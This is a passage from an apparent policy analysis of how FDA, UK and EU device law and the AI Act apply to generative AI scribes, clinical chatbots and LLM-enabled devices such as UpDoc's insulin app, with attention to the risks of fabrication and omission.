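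FDA does not enforce the rules against every such product. Under its 2019 policy on device software, reproduced in Innolitics' *2019 FDA Guidance*, it applies its authority to only some functions. Early drafts of the decision support guidance would also have exempted some patient tools, but FDA dropped that proposal in 2022 and did not bring it back in 2026.

A wellness chatbot that encourages people to sleep more, without mentioning disease, falls under the statutory exclusion. FDA also generally leaves alone low-risk software that draws well-accepted links between healthy habits and a lower risk of certain chronic conditions. This policy could cover a statement such as "Walking more may reduce your risk of heart disease," but not "your chest tightness sounds like angina."

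General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside device law because their makers don't sell them for a medical purpose. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. People still use them for health. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of LLM users had used one for mental health, and said that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

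OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a more difficult case. Unveiled on 7 January 2026, the day after FDA issued its guidance, it tailors answers to the medical records and wearable data that users upload. McCarty (2026) suggests in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use could bring the company to FDA's attention. Under the statute, patients' use is the greater concern, because Congress exempted some advice to professionals but none to patients.

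The exclusions for records and test results don't cover software intended to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI would therefore have to show that the product has no medical purpose or is for wellness only, or rely on FDA's discretion. Those arguments are easier to make for a chatbot that explains what cholesterol is than for one that tells a user what their own result means and what to do about it. FDA has not publicly settled the question.

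FDA has been restrained even when a chatbot does more than advise. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions autonomously. Doctronic also offers an "AI doctor" that discusses symptoms with users and suggests diagnoses. Ranji wrote the same month that the prescribing program looks like a medical device, but that FDA had not yet sought to regulate Doctronic.

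### Software that drafts a radiology report from an image

Software that analyses an X-ray and drafts the report is a device because it fails the first condition. It is still a device if a radiologist reviews the draft.

FDA's guidance extends enforcement discretion to software that works only from a radiologist's findings on an image and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis, based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise. If the software also analyses the image or makes measurements, FDA oversight applies.

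The line between software that the FDA reviews and software that it doesn't depends on the input, so it matches the risk of fabrication only loosely. An LLM that works only from the radiologist's words can still add a lung nodule that the radiologist never mentioned, though the radiologist has just looked at the image and has a good chance of noticing.

### What the August 2026 discussion paper leaves open

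FDA's discussion paper, released on 18 August 2026, covers how the agency might assess and monitor generative devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it does not explain when a generative function is a device. FDA acknowledges only that "some or all" of the generative functions now in use in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its oversight.

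FDA's paper does not change policy. It also does not address whether the approaches it discusses would fit the agency's existing statutory authority, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The comment period closed on 19 October, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies keep to administrative tools because nobody wants to be the test case for FDA review.

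### Who oversees the excluded tools

The health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, sets the main federal rules for excluded tools and runs the certification programme for electronic record systems. Certified systems support the care given by 78% of office-based physicians and more than 96% of hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

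A rule called HTI-1 requires developers of certified systems to disclose information about the AI and other predictive tools they supply with those systems. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes these disclosures, which the office calls AI "model cards". They can help a hospital judge a tool, but the disclosure requirement doesn't limit how often the tool fabricates content. It also may not cover a scribe that a hospital buys separately from its record system.

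ASTP/ONC now wants to drop the model cards. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5 and published on 29 December 2025, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that it would also remove related risk management requirements. The office's stated reasons are that model cards have no demonstrated clinical utility and that the White House wants less regulation of AI.

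The first reason may hold for doctors, since few would stop to read a model card between patients, but a hospital committee choosing between two products could still use one. Comments on HTI-5 closed in February 2026, and in August ASTP/ONC still described it as a proposed rule. If the rule takes effect, the exclusion for patient records will still depend on certification, but developers will have less to do to get certified.

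The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-backed group, have jointly published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI.

Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres check AI tools closely before using them. Small rural hospitals are unlikely to have the staff to do the same. Owens thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well after the sale, but says that in her experience "that's not always happening".

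Courts may eventually have to decide who pays when an excluded tool harms a patient. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that liability for malfunctions and misread results remains an issue whether or not FDA reviews a product. The commentator in KevinMD expects much of that liability to fall on the physician who accepted the recommendation.

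## How EU law classifies software that generates clinical text

A company that sells clinical software in the EU has to work out whether the product has a medical purpose and, if it does, which risk class it belongs in. Nearly all software with a medical purpose needs a certificate from a notified body. Device law imposes no requirements on other software, so the distinction matters a great deal to scribe vendors. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion, under which a developer can keep diagnostic software outside device law by letting doctors review the basis for its advice.

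### When software counts as a device

Article 2(1) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease, among other purposes. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11), which national regulators revised in June 2025, explains how to apply this provision, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the MDR means.

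A manufacturer first checks that the product is software and that it isn't an accessory to another device or a means of controlling one. A scribe or chatbot sold on its own is then a device if it meets three conditions:

1. It does more to data than store, archive, communicate or losslessly compress it, or perform a "simple search".
2. It does this for the benefit of individual patients. Scientific literature and generic treatment pathways don't qualify.
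3. It has one of the medical purposes in Article 2(1).

The guidance states explicitly that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, does not affect whether software qualifies as a medical device. An AI scribe would therefore not become a device by fabricating content, even if it did so in every note.

### Why rewriting is more than a simple search

In a simple search, software finds records by matching their labels against the user's criteria. A GP who asks for every cardiology letter from 2025 gets the letters back unchanged. An LLM that reads the same letters and writes "known angina, stopped statin in spring" has done more than a simple search, because it has composed a new sentence that may include something found in none of the letters. The summary isn't lossless compression either, because nobody could reconstruct the letters from it.

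Rewriting by an LLM therefore goes well beyond simple search. The regulators don't discuss it by name, but they say that a search using natural language processing is no longer simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices* (Blatti, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from the way these models generate text. *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU* (Sideri, 2025) calls the near absence of AI software and ChatGPT-type systems from the guidance's examples "an obvious omission".

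Software can pass this test without being a medical device. A word processor also changes text, and the regulators list word processing as non-medical. Under their guidance, software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device only if it does so for a medical purpose. The dispute about scribes is mostly over whether they meet that condition.

### Rule 11 and the pull towards class IIa

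The MDR's Rule 11 sorts device software into classes.

| What the manufacturer intends the software to do | Class |
|---|---|
| Inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitor physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitor vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
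| Anything else | I |

If software fits several rows, the strictest class applies. The Medical Device Coordination Group reads the first row broadly enough to cover almost all device software, because such software generally works by informing medical decisions. One of the few products left in class I is an app that turns symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says virtually no device software is in class I under the current rule.

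Lawmakers wrote Rule 11 because software usually harms people indirectly, through information that is incorrect, incomplete or late. Fabrication and omission fit that description. To choose a class, the manufacturer has to consider what harm a decision based on the software's information is reasonably likely to cause if that information is wrong. Errors therefore affect a device's class, but not whether a product counts as a device. A low error rate doesn't obviously justify a lower class, because the manufacturer has to assume the error has happened.

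### A scribe that only summarises

A vendor's best argument that its software is not a medical device is that documentation isn't a medical purpose. In *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a case under the older device directive, the Court of Justice held that a product used in a medical context is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose. Regulators' examples of software that is not a device also include record systems that only replace paper files and speech-to-text systems used to pass on information.

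Blatti argues the opposite, treating diagnosis as a process that starts when the doctor takes a history and ends when the patient hears the result. An MRI scanner is a device because it gives the doctor information to reason from, even though it doesn't make the final diagnosis. A scribe records the history and a summariser selects what the doctor will read, so both are part of the diagnostic process. Both also benefit individual patients, because the MDR counts better patient management as a clinical benefit and vendors advertise that benefit.

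The comparison with a scanner is weaker for a scribe, which mostly writes down what the doctor has just heard, whereas a scanner shows her something she could not otherwise see. It is stronger for software that condenses hundreds of old documents, because the reader may never open the originals. The same argument might also make video-call software a medical device, since video calls contribute to history-taking too, yet regulators treat video systems as general communication tools. Blatti accepts that each product needs its own assessment and that device status could badly slow the market.

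Blatti also suggests that the Commission could add healthcare LLMs to Annex XVI, the MDR's list of regulated products without a medical purpose, such as liposuction equipment. This would avoid the argument about purpose, but the Commission would have to show that the models resemble existing devices in their characteristics and risks.

Sweden's Medical Products Agency inspected and tested an AI scribe and concluded that it belonged in at least class IIa, according to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*. The agency reasoned that the scribe provides transcripts, summaries and draft notes for use in continuing care, so somebody will later make a clinical decision from the note even if nobody makes one during the consultation. MHRA considered the same fact and reached the opposite conclusion.

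The Swedish finding probably doesn't cover every scribe. The product had apparently been in class I, so its manufacturer already accepted that it was a device, and the agency also pointed to functions that involved inference. A vendor that makes no medical claim and sells a simpler product could argue that Rule 11 doesn't apply. Tandem Health also sells a scribe, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators treat its competitors.

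Other countries may decide differently. The law firm Osborne Clarke says member states have disagreed on both questions since the MDR took effect, which has created legal uncertainty and barriers to market access.

The same software can face different rules within the UK, because Northern Ireland applies EU device law. In Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises does not need to be registered as a device, provided its manufacturer makes no medical claims for it. In Northern Ireland, the vendor has to apply the MDR and, if the Swedish reasoning is right, may need a notified body's certificate.

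### A scribe that suggests diagnoses

A scribe that writes "Consider urgent referral for suspected angina" is a medical device in the EU if the manufacturer built it to offer such advice. The regulators give a similar example, software inside a record system that analyses a patient's history, symptoms and results to recommend treatment. The scribe is a device even if a doctor can check its reasoning, and Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher.

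The scribe could also fall into a higher class. If it suggests acid reflux for the man with chest pain, the GP agrees and the man dies of a heart attack a week later, a literal reading of Rule 11 would put the scribe in class III. The manufacturer would reply that one suggestion is not reasonably likely to mislead a GP who has examined the patient and ordered an ECG. The regulators point to an international framework that considers both how much the information contributes to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. A manufacturer that limits its claims to minor, non-urgent conditions therefore has a better case for class IIa.

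If the scribe has no diagnostic feature and the model invents "Impression: stable angina", that error probably doesn't by itself make the scribe a medical device under EU law. It doesn't in Britain.

### An LLM that answers treatment questions

A doctor might ask an LLM, "What is the first-line treatment for stable angina?" An answer drawn from guidelines isn't directed at a particular patient, so it resembles the scientific literature and generic pathways that the regulators exclude. The same doctor might also type, "58-year-old man, takes ramipril, blood pressure 152/90, chest tightness on stairs. What should I add?" Software intended to answer that second question supports a decision about an individual patient and belongs in class IIa or higher.

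Users can type general medical questions and questions about a particular patient into the same box. Intended purpose decides whether the software counts as a medical device, so a company that wants to sell it as a reference tool would have to avoid promising help with particular patients. The company's position would be more convincing if the software also declined to answer questions containing patient details. A company that does claim its software helps with particular patients needs clinical evidence to support that claim.

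General-purpose chatbots usually don't count as medical devices under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, because its preamble excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. Blatti thinks this argument is weakening as companies release models built for medicine, such as MedGemma, which Google designed to interpret medical images and text.

### What the AI Act adds

Most of the requirements in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs outside assessment under the MDR. Device regulators and the EU's AI Board explained how the two laws overlap in a June 2025 question-and-answer document, MDCG 2025-6.

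Under the AI Act, as described in DocMCP Knowledge's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), devices in class IIa and above are normally high-risk, while most class I devices are not. A device that a hospital builds for its own use is also not high-risk, even though it can fabricate clinical content as readily as one the hospital buys. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not change a device's MDR class, and manufacturers can handle both sets of requirements in one quality system and one technical file.

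The AI Act's articles on accuracy, human oversight and logging are the most relevant to fabrication. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes them in its consolidated text.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and manufacturers must declare that level in the instructions. In principle, a hospital could then check an AI scribe's fabrication rate before buying it, but the Act sets no required figure or measurement method for generated text. The measured rate depends heavily on whether reasonable inferences count as fabrications, and a manufacturer could honestly declare the rate with or without them.

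**Human oversight.** The manufacturer must design the system so that people can supervise it effectively, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Blatti suggests a scribe that lets the clinician click on any word and hear that part of the consultation, and says Abridge already links its notes to the evidence in this way. A GP who clicked on the fabricated "no radiation to arm or jaw" should find no matching audio, but she would have to be suspicious enough to click. This approach to clinician review is still more useful than the MHRA's, because the manufacturer has to make review workable. In Britain, the expectation of review helps keep a scribe outside device law.

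**Logging.** The system must record events automatically so that people can trace problems. In the English case of the false diabetes summary, a good log could show whether a member of staff saved the wrong version, as claimed. But the Act doesn't clearly require a scribe to keep every draft, and without the drafts a log may show only that somebody saved a summary.

Hospitals that use high-risk systems have duties too, such as assigning oversight to people with suitable training. These duties add to the MDR's requirements for incident reporting and monitoring.

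A scribe that isn't a device avoids all of this unless it has one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. A lighter duty may still apply, which requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Since 2 December 2026 this has applied even to systems that were on the market before August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Act exempts aids to standard editing, and some vendors may try to rely on that exemption. A mark could help the next scribe or doctor see that software wrote a sentence, but it wouldn't show whether the sentence is true.

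### The Digital Omnibus and the fight over the product list

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The original date for AI in products was 2 August 2027, so device manufacturers gained a year.

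The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess products were late, which made compliance harder than expected. This is a good reason for generated text, since a duty to declare accuracy means little until people agree on how to measure it. But hospitals will buy many AI scribes before August 2028, and products already on sale by then come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. The MDR applies in the meantime, so the delay matters least for products that a notified body has already examined.

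Industry wanted more than a delay. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products covered by Section B, and lawmakers instead add similar requirements to those products' own laws later.

Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The political agreement of 7 May left out this change, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports, and the adopted regulation still lists the MDR among the Section A laws. Industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026) by the trade association MedTech Europe.

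MedTech Europe had argued for a single route, with the AI requirements built into the MDR. The argument has some merit, because a notified body already examines a class IIa scribe's risk management and clinical evidence, and a second set of paperwork won't necessarily help it find more fabrications. But the change would also have removed duties that the MDR doesn't duplicate. Slides from the Dutch standards body NEN (2026) list the AI Act's requirements for healthcare institutions among those that would no longer apply. Losing those requirements would have been a real loss, because the MDR is aimed mainly at manufacturers, and fabrications are caught or missed by people in clinics.

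The final text makes a partial concession to industry. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. If an ultrasound machine has a built-in LLM that only saves typing, its manufacturer could now argue that the LLM is not a safety component. The narrower definition does not help the manufacturer of a stand-alone scribe that is itself a class IIa device.

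### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

The argument over the AI Act's product list continues, because a separate bill would also move medical devices to Section B. The European Commission published the bill, *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025), on 16 December 2025, and its full title mentions amending the list. The bill was still going through the legislative process in March 2026, when Amand-Eeckhout described it for the European Parliament in *Medical devices simplifying the rules* (2026). An evaluation had found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

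The bigger change for generative software is to Rule 11. Software used for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring would generally start in class I instead of class IIa, as Gleiss Lutz explains. The main benefit for manufacturers is that products moved to class I would no longer need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025).

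Commission official Alkhayat told a meeting covered by RAPS that the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk, and that the Commission had also considered the growing emphasis on monitoring software after sale. Rule 11 treats very different products alike. A headache diary app and a scribe that suggests cancer diagnoses can both need a notified body, and the expense is hardest on small companies.

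COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, supports simplification, but its *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* says that terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. For example, the manufacturer would say that the sentence "Consider urgent referral for suspected angina" informs the GP's decision, but it may well drive the decision when the GP is busy.

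The stronger objection concerns software that nobody outside the company has checked. A buyer can try a headache diary and see whether it works, but a scribe's false sentences are fluent and can easily go unnoticed. Finding out how often they occur requires careful reviewers to check hundreds of notes. A notified body can at least demand that evidence before the software is sold.

The AI Act wouldn't fill the gap, because it classes a device as high-risk only if the device needs outside assessment. Software that dropped to class I would generally lose its high-risk status too, even if medical devices stayed in Section A. A scribe that suggests diagnoses could then be sold in the EU on its manufacturer's own declaration, with no duty under the AI Act to state its accuracy, keep logs or make its notes easy to check.

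## Which generative devices have been authorised

In September 2026 Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative device. Three months earlier, the Californian company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for an insulin app that talks to patients, calling it the first cleared software device to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). MedTech Dive quoted UpDoc's chief executive on FDA's plans in the September article but didn't mention the clearance.

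Both statements can be true if a device can contain an LLM without being a generative device. Whether UpDoc fits that description depends on what its model does, which the public documents on its clearance largely show.

### What FDA cleared

FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the device (K253281) 85 days later, on 23 December. Neither of the two public documents describing the device mentions a language model. One is the 510(k) summary, which UpDoc wrote and FDA (2025) released with its clearance letter. The other is FDA's shorter *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

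UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. People who start insulin often begin on a low dose and raise it in steps until their blood glucose comes into range, which can take several appointments. The clinician enters a plan in UpDoc's web portal, including the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose target and rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms, and the app gives the next dose.

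The software behind the app has two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. The Conversation Service lets patients report their data by voice or chat and receive instructions. According to the 510(k) summary, the cloud software computes doses from the clinician's settings; judging by the names, the Clinical Service probably does this. No single dose adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise.

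UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator made by Hygieia. The FDA cleared d-Nav's phone app in 2019 (Caffrey, 2019, *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*). Patients type their readings into d-Nav on a keypad. UpDoc argued that both products do the same job, and that the main differences were voice and chat entry, symptom reports and a safety lock. That argument works because the conversation replaces the keypad and does not change the calculation.

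UpDoc submitted results from software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing. In the usability study, patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks, and FDA concluded that they could do so without errors that would compromise safety. The decision summary doesn't give the number of participants or an error rate for spoken readings.

UpDoc's press release cites a clinical trial of voice-based insulin management that its founders led at Stanford. The trial ended in December 2022, according to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a chronology by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc reportedly used in 2024. The trial is decent evidence for adjusting insulin by voice, but it provides little evidence of how accurately a newer model records what patients tell it.

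The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan, a list of changes that UpDoc may make without a new application. The changes include more types of insulin, more languages and new ways to enter data. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Neither document lists replacing the language model as a permitted change.

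### Fabrications the design prevents and those that remain

A hypothetical patient injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. Under her doctor's plan, the software averages three fasting glucose readings and adds two units if the average is above 130 mg/dL.

A general chatbot asked for the patient's next dose might make up a figure, such as 30 units, and justify it fluently. UpDoc's design largely prevents this, because a formula calculates the dose within limits set by the clinician. The software also does not make diagnoses, so it should not tell her that her tiredness is anaemia.

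The formula gives the right dose only if the readings are correct. Hers are 124, 127 and 115, which average 122, so her dose should stay the same. If the software mishears "one-fifteen" as "one-fifty", the average becomes 133.7 and the app changes her dose to 22 units. A model could also fabricate a reading. For example, if she says this morning's was "about the same as yesterday", the model might enter yesterday's 127. Some researchers would accept that as a reasonable inference in a clinical note, but a dose calculator needs the actual meter reading.

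The 20% limit keeps the dose error from one wrong reading small, at most four units in her case, but errors in the same direction can add up. Four 20% increases would more than double a dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Under a plan that allows an increase every three days, that would take 12 days, unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum first. A model that made consistent errors with one patient's accent might cause this, but random mishearings are unlikely to, since some of the readings would be too low.

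Symptoms are probably the weaker point. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells her to seek medical attention, so an invented symptom would usually lead only to a phone call. A missed symptom is more dangerous. If she says she felt "a bit shaky last night" and the model records no symptoms, the software may raise her dose when her glucose is already falling too low. It could do the same if the model entered "no symptoms" without having asked, which is the same error as "no radiation to arm or jaw" in the chest pain note.

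The model could also misstate the answer. Patients can receive instructions in conversation, and the public documents don't specify whether the LLM writes these itself or relays fixed text. If the Clinical Service returns 22 units and the agent gives 32, the record of current instructions in the app protects the patient only if she checks it.

Innolitics similarly writes that the riskiest question about the design is "Will the model extract and route the right facts?" There is no public figure for how often it does. The change plan requires data imported from new sources to match manually entered values exactly, but it isn't clear whether a spoken reading counts as imported data.

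Even if UpDoc recorded 300 spoken readings correctly in a test, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the usual upper limit after no errors in *n* trials is roughly 3/*n*). At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would have three or four wrong values a year. Patients who connect a Bluetooth meter or a continuous glucose monitor avoid this problem for glucose, but they still have to report symptoms themselves.

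### Whether UpDoc is a generative device

For its November 2024 advisory committee meeting, FDA defined a generative device as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". FDA explained that the AI must "play a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enable its output".

UpDoc's primary function is to calculate an insulin dose, which is also its main output. A patient can type in every reading by hand and should get the same dose without speaking to the agent. On this view, UpDoc is a dose calculator with an LLM for convenience, and the spokesperson was right that FDA had authorised no generative device. UpDoc could also be right that it was the first to get a patient-facing LLM through clearance. This reading is an inference from the definition, and FDA does not appear to have confirmed it.

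The definition can also support the opposite answer because it covers functionality as well as output. For a patient who does everything by voice, the agent handles every input and delivers every instruction. UpDoc's marketing strongly supports this reading. The press release describes "physician-grade agentic AI" that adjusts medicines, helps with laboratory orders and coordinates care. The 510(k) summary does not describe ordering tests, so the documents do not show that FDA reviewed everything in the press release.

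The department's count may simply have missed UpDoc. FDA compiles its public list of AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in marketing authorisation documents, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. A device whose summary never mentions a language model could easily be missed. In 2025 the agency said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain LLMs or other foundation models, which would settle questions like this one.

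On the day of UpDoc's announcement, the consultancy Innolitics noted that the press release might refer to an application newer than K253281 that had not yet appeared in FDA's database. By August, Innolitics was treating K253281 as the LLM clearance. The law firm Steptoe also dates the clearance to December in its publication *The Weekly Inference*.

The label has practical consequences. An FDA advisory committee recommended that evidence submitted before a generative device is sold should cover its hallucination rate and how consistently it gives the same result, according to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). UpDoc's public documents report neither. FDA put the app in an existing category for drug dose calculators, under a regulation written for software that predicts lung function. Innolitics points out that this regulation lacks the detailed special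 controls of many newer device categories. If UpDoc had gone through De Novo, FDA could have written controls for the language model, such as a minimum accuracy for spoken readings.

A model that chose the dose itself would probably have faced a harder review. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its proposed risk scale, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports.

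Commentators expect others to copy UpDoc's approach. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes narrow products with preset clinical limits as the direction FDA is taking. Steptoe agrees that UpDoc succeeded by "keeping the model away from the decisions", but expects each later applicant to give the model a little more of the decision. This is plausible under the 510(k) route, because the model's role could grow from one predicate to the next without any single application looking like a large step.

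### Software that generates images

FDA's definition of generative AI has always covered more than text. The version in the August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by RAPS, still includes "images, videos, audio, text, and other digital content". On a literal reading, it is hard to defend the claim that FDA has authorised no generative device.

*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), a review of 1,016 authorisations, found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data and none that involved an LLM. Some of those devices may use methods that FDA would not call generative, but at least one very likely qualifies.

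A newer example is MRI2CT's NextMR, which produces a three-dimensional picture of the bones of the lower spine from an ordinary MRI scan, according to Imaging Technology News' *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026). Doctors usually use CT to see bone in detail, so the software supplies an image that the scanner did not take. It could fabricate too, for instance by drawing a smooth vertebra where the patient has a crack.

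FDA officials seem in practice to reserve the word "generative" for chatbots, report writers and similar systems. There is a reasonable case for treating these differently from software that generates images. A company can measure how far a generated image differs at every point from a real CT scan of the same patient, but a drafted report has no single correct version to compare it with.

The number of generative devices authorised in the US depends on the definition. It is probably over 100 if devices that generate synthetic images count, and at least one if any device with an LLM counts. There seem to be none if the clinical output must be text written by the LLM, such as a drafted report or a suggested diagnosis.

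### Breakthrough designations for draft reports

FDA granted breakthrough designation to some software that drafts radiology reports, and headlines in 2026 sometimes made this sound like authorisation. The designation gives a developer faster and closer contact with reviewers, but it does not permit sale, and FDA grants it before deciding whether the device is safe and effective.

In March, Cognita became the first of three companies to announce an FDA breakthrough device designation for report drafting. Its product uses a vision language model, which takes in an image and produces text, to assess a chest X-ray and draft a report for a radiologist to finalise. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in the company's preliminary internal results, radiologists interpreted X-rays 18% more efficiently with the software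 and their detection of various findings improved by 16% to 65%.

Aidoc followed in June with First Read, which also drafts text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November. Its software uses the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. This should help it make real comparisons with earlier scans instead of inventing them, but a mistake in an old report could reappear in the new one as a current finding.

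The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), says the device is for investigational use only. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). In internal tests covering 14 types of finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed.

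Those results are promising for omissions, but they don't measure fabrication. A hospital would also want to know how often a draft described a nodule that wasn't there, and how often the radiologist deleted it. The second question is more pressing because of the time saving, since a radiologist who finishes in half the time may have been spared the typing or may have looked at the image less carefully.

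Harrison.ai says 16% of devices with the designation have ever received FDA marketing authorisation, though recent designations lower that figure because their developers have had little time to gather evidence. The company has clearance for two of its own four designated products. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has also given the designation to a Modella AI tool that analyses pathology images and clinical data. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced US clearance for software that drafts radiology reports.

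### Cleared detection software built on foundation models

FDA has cleared imaging software that uses a foundation model but writes no text. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for Chest XRay, which marks suspected lung nodules, pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and other abnormalities on an X-ray (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

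Aidoc received clearance earlier in the year for triage software, which flags scans that may need urgent attention. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists that clearance among the landmark authorisations for AI devices.

These products can mark a healthy patch of lung or miss a tumour, but their manufacturers can count such errors, as they can for any conventional device. A radiologist can also check a false mark by looking at the spot it marks. If she reads a false sentence such as "unchanged since the previous scan", she may look for an earlier scan that doesn't exist, but more likely she won't check at all.

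First Read shares its underlying architecture with Aidoc's Triage product, so a company can have one product cleared while another built on similar technology still awaits authorisation. FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, states that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Clearance for marking nodules is therefore poor evidence that the same model can be trusted to describe them.

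### Generative products with no outside review

Some generative health software is on sale in the US without authorisation because its maker decided that it didn't need any. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative feature that analyses data from its over-the-counter glucose sensors and offers users personalised wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require a submission to FDA. Unlike UpDoc's software, which also uses generative AI with glucose readings, it does not tell patients how much insulin to take. FDA has also let some companies offer generative products without premarket authorisation through its TEMPO pilot, including a voice agent from Limbic that provides cognitive behavioural therapy.

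In the EU and Britain, a manufacturer can lawfully market a generative product as a class I medical device solely on its own declaration that the product complies. NHS England once required scribes to have class I status. Scribes generate clinical notes, so these were generative devices by any sensible definition, at a time when FDA, by its own account, had authorised none. When MHRA excluded scribes that only summarise from its definition of a medical device, the number of generative devices in Britain presumably fell, although the products had not changed.

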